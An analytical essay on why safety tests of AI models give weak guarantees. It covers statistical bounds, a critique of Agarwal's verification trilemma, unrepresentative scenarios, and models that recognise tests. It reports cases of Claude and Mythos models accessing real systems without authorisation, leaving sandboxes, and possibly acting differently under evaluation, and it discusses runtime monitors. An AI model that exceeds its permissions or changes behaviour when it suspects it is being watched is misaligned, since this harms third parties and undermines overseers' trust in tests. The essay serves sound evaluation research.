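Suppose people use the model a million times on tasks like those in the tests. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 failures. The actual number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the model has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but will still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

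Lowering the bound takes many more tests. If the developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any failure in a million uses, the failure rate must be below about one in 20 million, and showing that takes about 58 million tests without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If the graders catch only 80 per cent of failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures give a bound of one in 800 instead of one in 1,000. Developers do miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had left out.

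### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means that it runs in time at most polynomial in the size of the system's description. Agarwal gives two reasons. The first is that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, and verifying Turing-complete systems is undecidable. The second, the "statistical barrier", is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system may behave perfectly on all of them.

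A simple system illustrates the second argument. It receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ and 0 otherwise. We call the system aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't distinguish them.

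Agarwal then calculates how many aligned systems a sound verifier must reject:

1. The verifier tries n inputs, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most n + 1 intervals.
2. At least one of these intervals has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more.
3. Place the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that interval.
4. All systems with a threshold inside the interval now give the same answers. Half are misaligned, so a sound verifier must reject them all, including aligned ones that cover a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

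With nine inputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the gap is 0.05. If the boundary is also at 0.05, the verifier has to reject every aligned system, because they all give the same nine answers as the misaligned system with θ = 0.06.

The calculation places the boundary only after the verifier has chosen its inputs, but the boundary is part of the definition of alignment, so the verifier should know it in advance. One test at x = 0.05 is then nearly enough, because it shrinks the gap from an interval to a single point. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05, and the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05.

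Even a verifier that learns the boundary last can do much better than Agarwal's bound if it chooses each input based on the previous answers. It tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keeps halving the range in which θ can lie. After ten tests that range is 1/1,024 wide, whereas Agarwal's formula gives a gap of at least 1/22.

### Reading the system instead of querying it

The more important flaw is that the second argument counts only queries. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and measures the verifier's speed against the size of the system's parameters. Such a verifier can read θ and check whether it is at most 0.05. That comparison is sound, complete and fast for this family of systems, so the example, which was meant to illustrate the theorem, is a counterexample to it.

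The verification tools that Agarwal discusses also read parameters. In the paper's experiment, a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons is supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A tool that calculates ranges from the weights proved this for a smaller square with 49 per cent of the area. The proof covers infinitely many points and didn't require running the network on any of them.

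The tool reached no verdict on larger squares, which Agarwal presents as confirmation of the trilemma. But the method is known to give loose bounds, and the network may break the rule somewhere in the full square, in which case a complete verifier shouldn't certify it either. An exact check would be easy, because each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier only has to find its lowest output on each one.

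Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. The barrier would in fact disappear for networks of this kind and rules that consist of linear inequalities, because a fast algorithm could then read the weights and decide every case correctly.

In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. If infinitely many inputs are possible and nothing else is known about the system, a finite set of tests still cannot rule out a failure on an untested input. For verifiers that read the weights, the limit comes from NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case and not any particular model.

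For language models this distinction is still mostly theoretical, because nobody knows how to tell from a model's weights whether it is aligned. Agarwal's practical advice therefore holds up better than the theorem. A safety claim should state what its guarantee covers, what it leaves out, and which property of a perfect verifier it gives up. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure describes results on an internal set of prompts and gives no bound for others.

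### Which scenarios count

A measured failure rate is an average over the test scenarios that someone chose. Suppose a model fails in 30 per cent of the tasks that involve an exposed password and in no others. If a tenth of the test scenarios involve one, the measured rate is 3 per cent. If only one task in 10,000 involves one in ordinary use, the real rate is 0.003 per cent. For a customer whose tasks all involve exposed passwords, it is 30 per cent.

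Anthropic designed the Siren scenarios to be tempting, so the figures may well overstate how often the model would leave a typical sandbox. They could also be too low for kinds of temptation that the 26 environments don't include. 杨 reports Anthropic's warning that the figures aren't probabilities for real use.

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how models behave. Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when a few lines in the standing instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission.

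Other records give different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found only the four cases of unauthorised access that it already knew about, or about one in 120 million. These figures cover different models and different misbehaviour, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for it, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour for Claude.

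### When conditions change

The 3/n bound applies only while the model faces the kind of situation the developer tested. After release, customers connect the model to new tools, give it longer tasks and write their own instructions, and some people try to make it misbehave. Even three million clean tests in one setting give a very tight bound only for that setting.

Even during a test, conditions can differ from what the developer believes. In the four cases that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Actions that would have been harmless in a simulation were therefore intrusions into other people's real systems.

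Developers also change the model in response to tests. If they train a model on scenarios similar to those in an evaluation, its score may improve more than its behaviour elsewhere. 杨 reports that Anthropic is not yet sure why its newer models do better on Siren, but that training them to respect boundaries may have contributed. The improvement may carry over to other situations, but to find out, testers need scenarios that had no influence on the training.

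### Models that suspect a test

Tests are useful evidence only if the model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it. This is harder to assume of recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but in 90 per cent of them its output mentions that it might be in a test. At most 300 of the results then show how it behaves without test awareness. If test awareness doesn't affect its behaviour, the bound on its failure rate is still one in 1,000. If the effect is large, the relevant bound is 3/300, or one in 100. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can detect that it is in a test without mentioning it.

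Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. In the method cheema describes, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

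As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model might behave more carefully because it expects to be judged. It might also take more risks because it assumes nothing in a simulation can be harmed, in which case the tests would overstate the danger. The effect can differ between kinds of test, so a developer can't correct for it with a single factor.

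The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagree about why newer ones behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both would lower the measured rate of aggressive behaviour, but only better training would make the model safer in use. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing behaviour in situations that differ, as far as possible, only in how much they resemble a test.

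### The same limits on a simple machine

All these problems can affect a machine that is simple enough to analyse completely. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and kept pollution low only during the test. An engine controller has a small, fixed memory, so every question about its behaviour is decidable. The tests misled the regulators because they covered few driving conditions, road conditions differed, and the software could tell the two apart. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and reading the code could have exposed it too.

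A device that solved the halting problem would not let Anthropic predict which tasks its customers will set or whether a sandbox will have a configuration error next year. It might help determine what the model would do in a fully specified situation, but the developer would still have to specify the situations and decide which of the resulting actions are acceptable.

Developers can also make safety depend less on predictions about the model. O’Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren to test and tune a runtime monitor called auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic combined auto mode with clear instructions about the sandbox and a tool for reporting weaknesses. According to 杨, the rate of unauthorised use then fell to 0 per cent for five models and 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5. If the 0 per cent results came from 1,700 independent scenarios, the upper bound on the true rate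 is about 0.18 per cent. If the scenarios within each environment all pass or all fail together, there are in effect only 26 tests, and the bound is about 11 per cent.

Anthropic adds that such measures can't replace repairing the sandbox itself. Removing the weakness would make it impossible for the model to use it, whether or not the model suspects a test.
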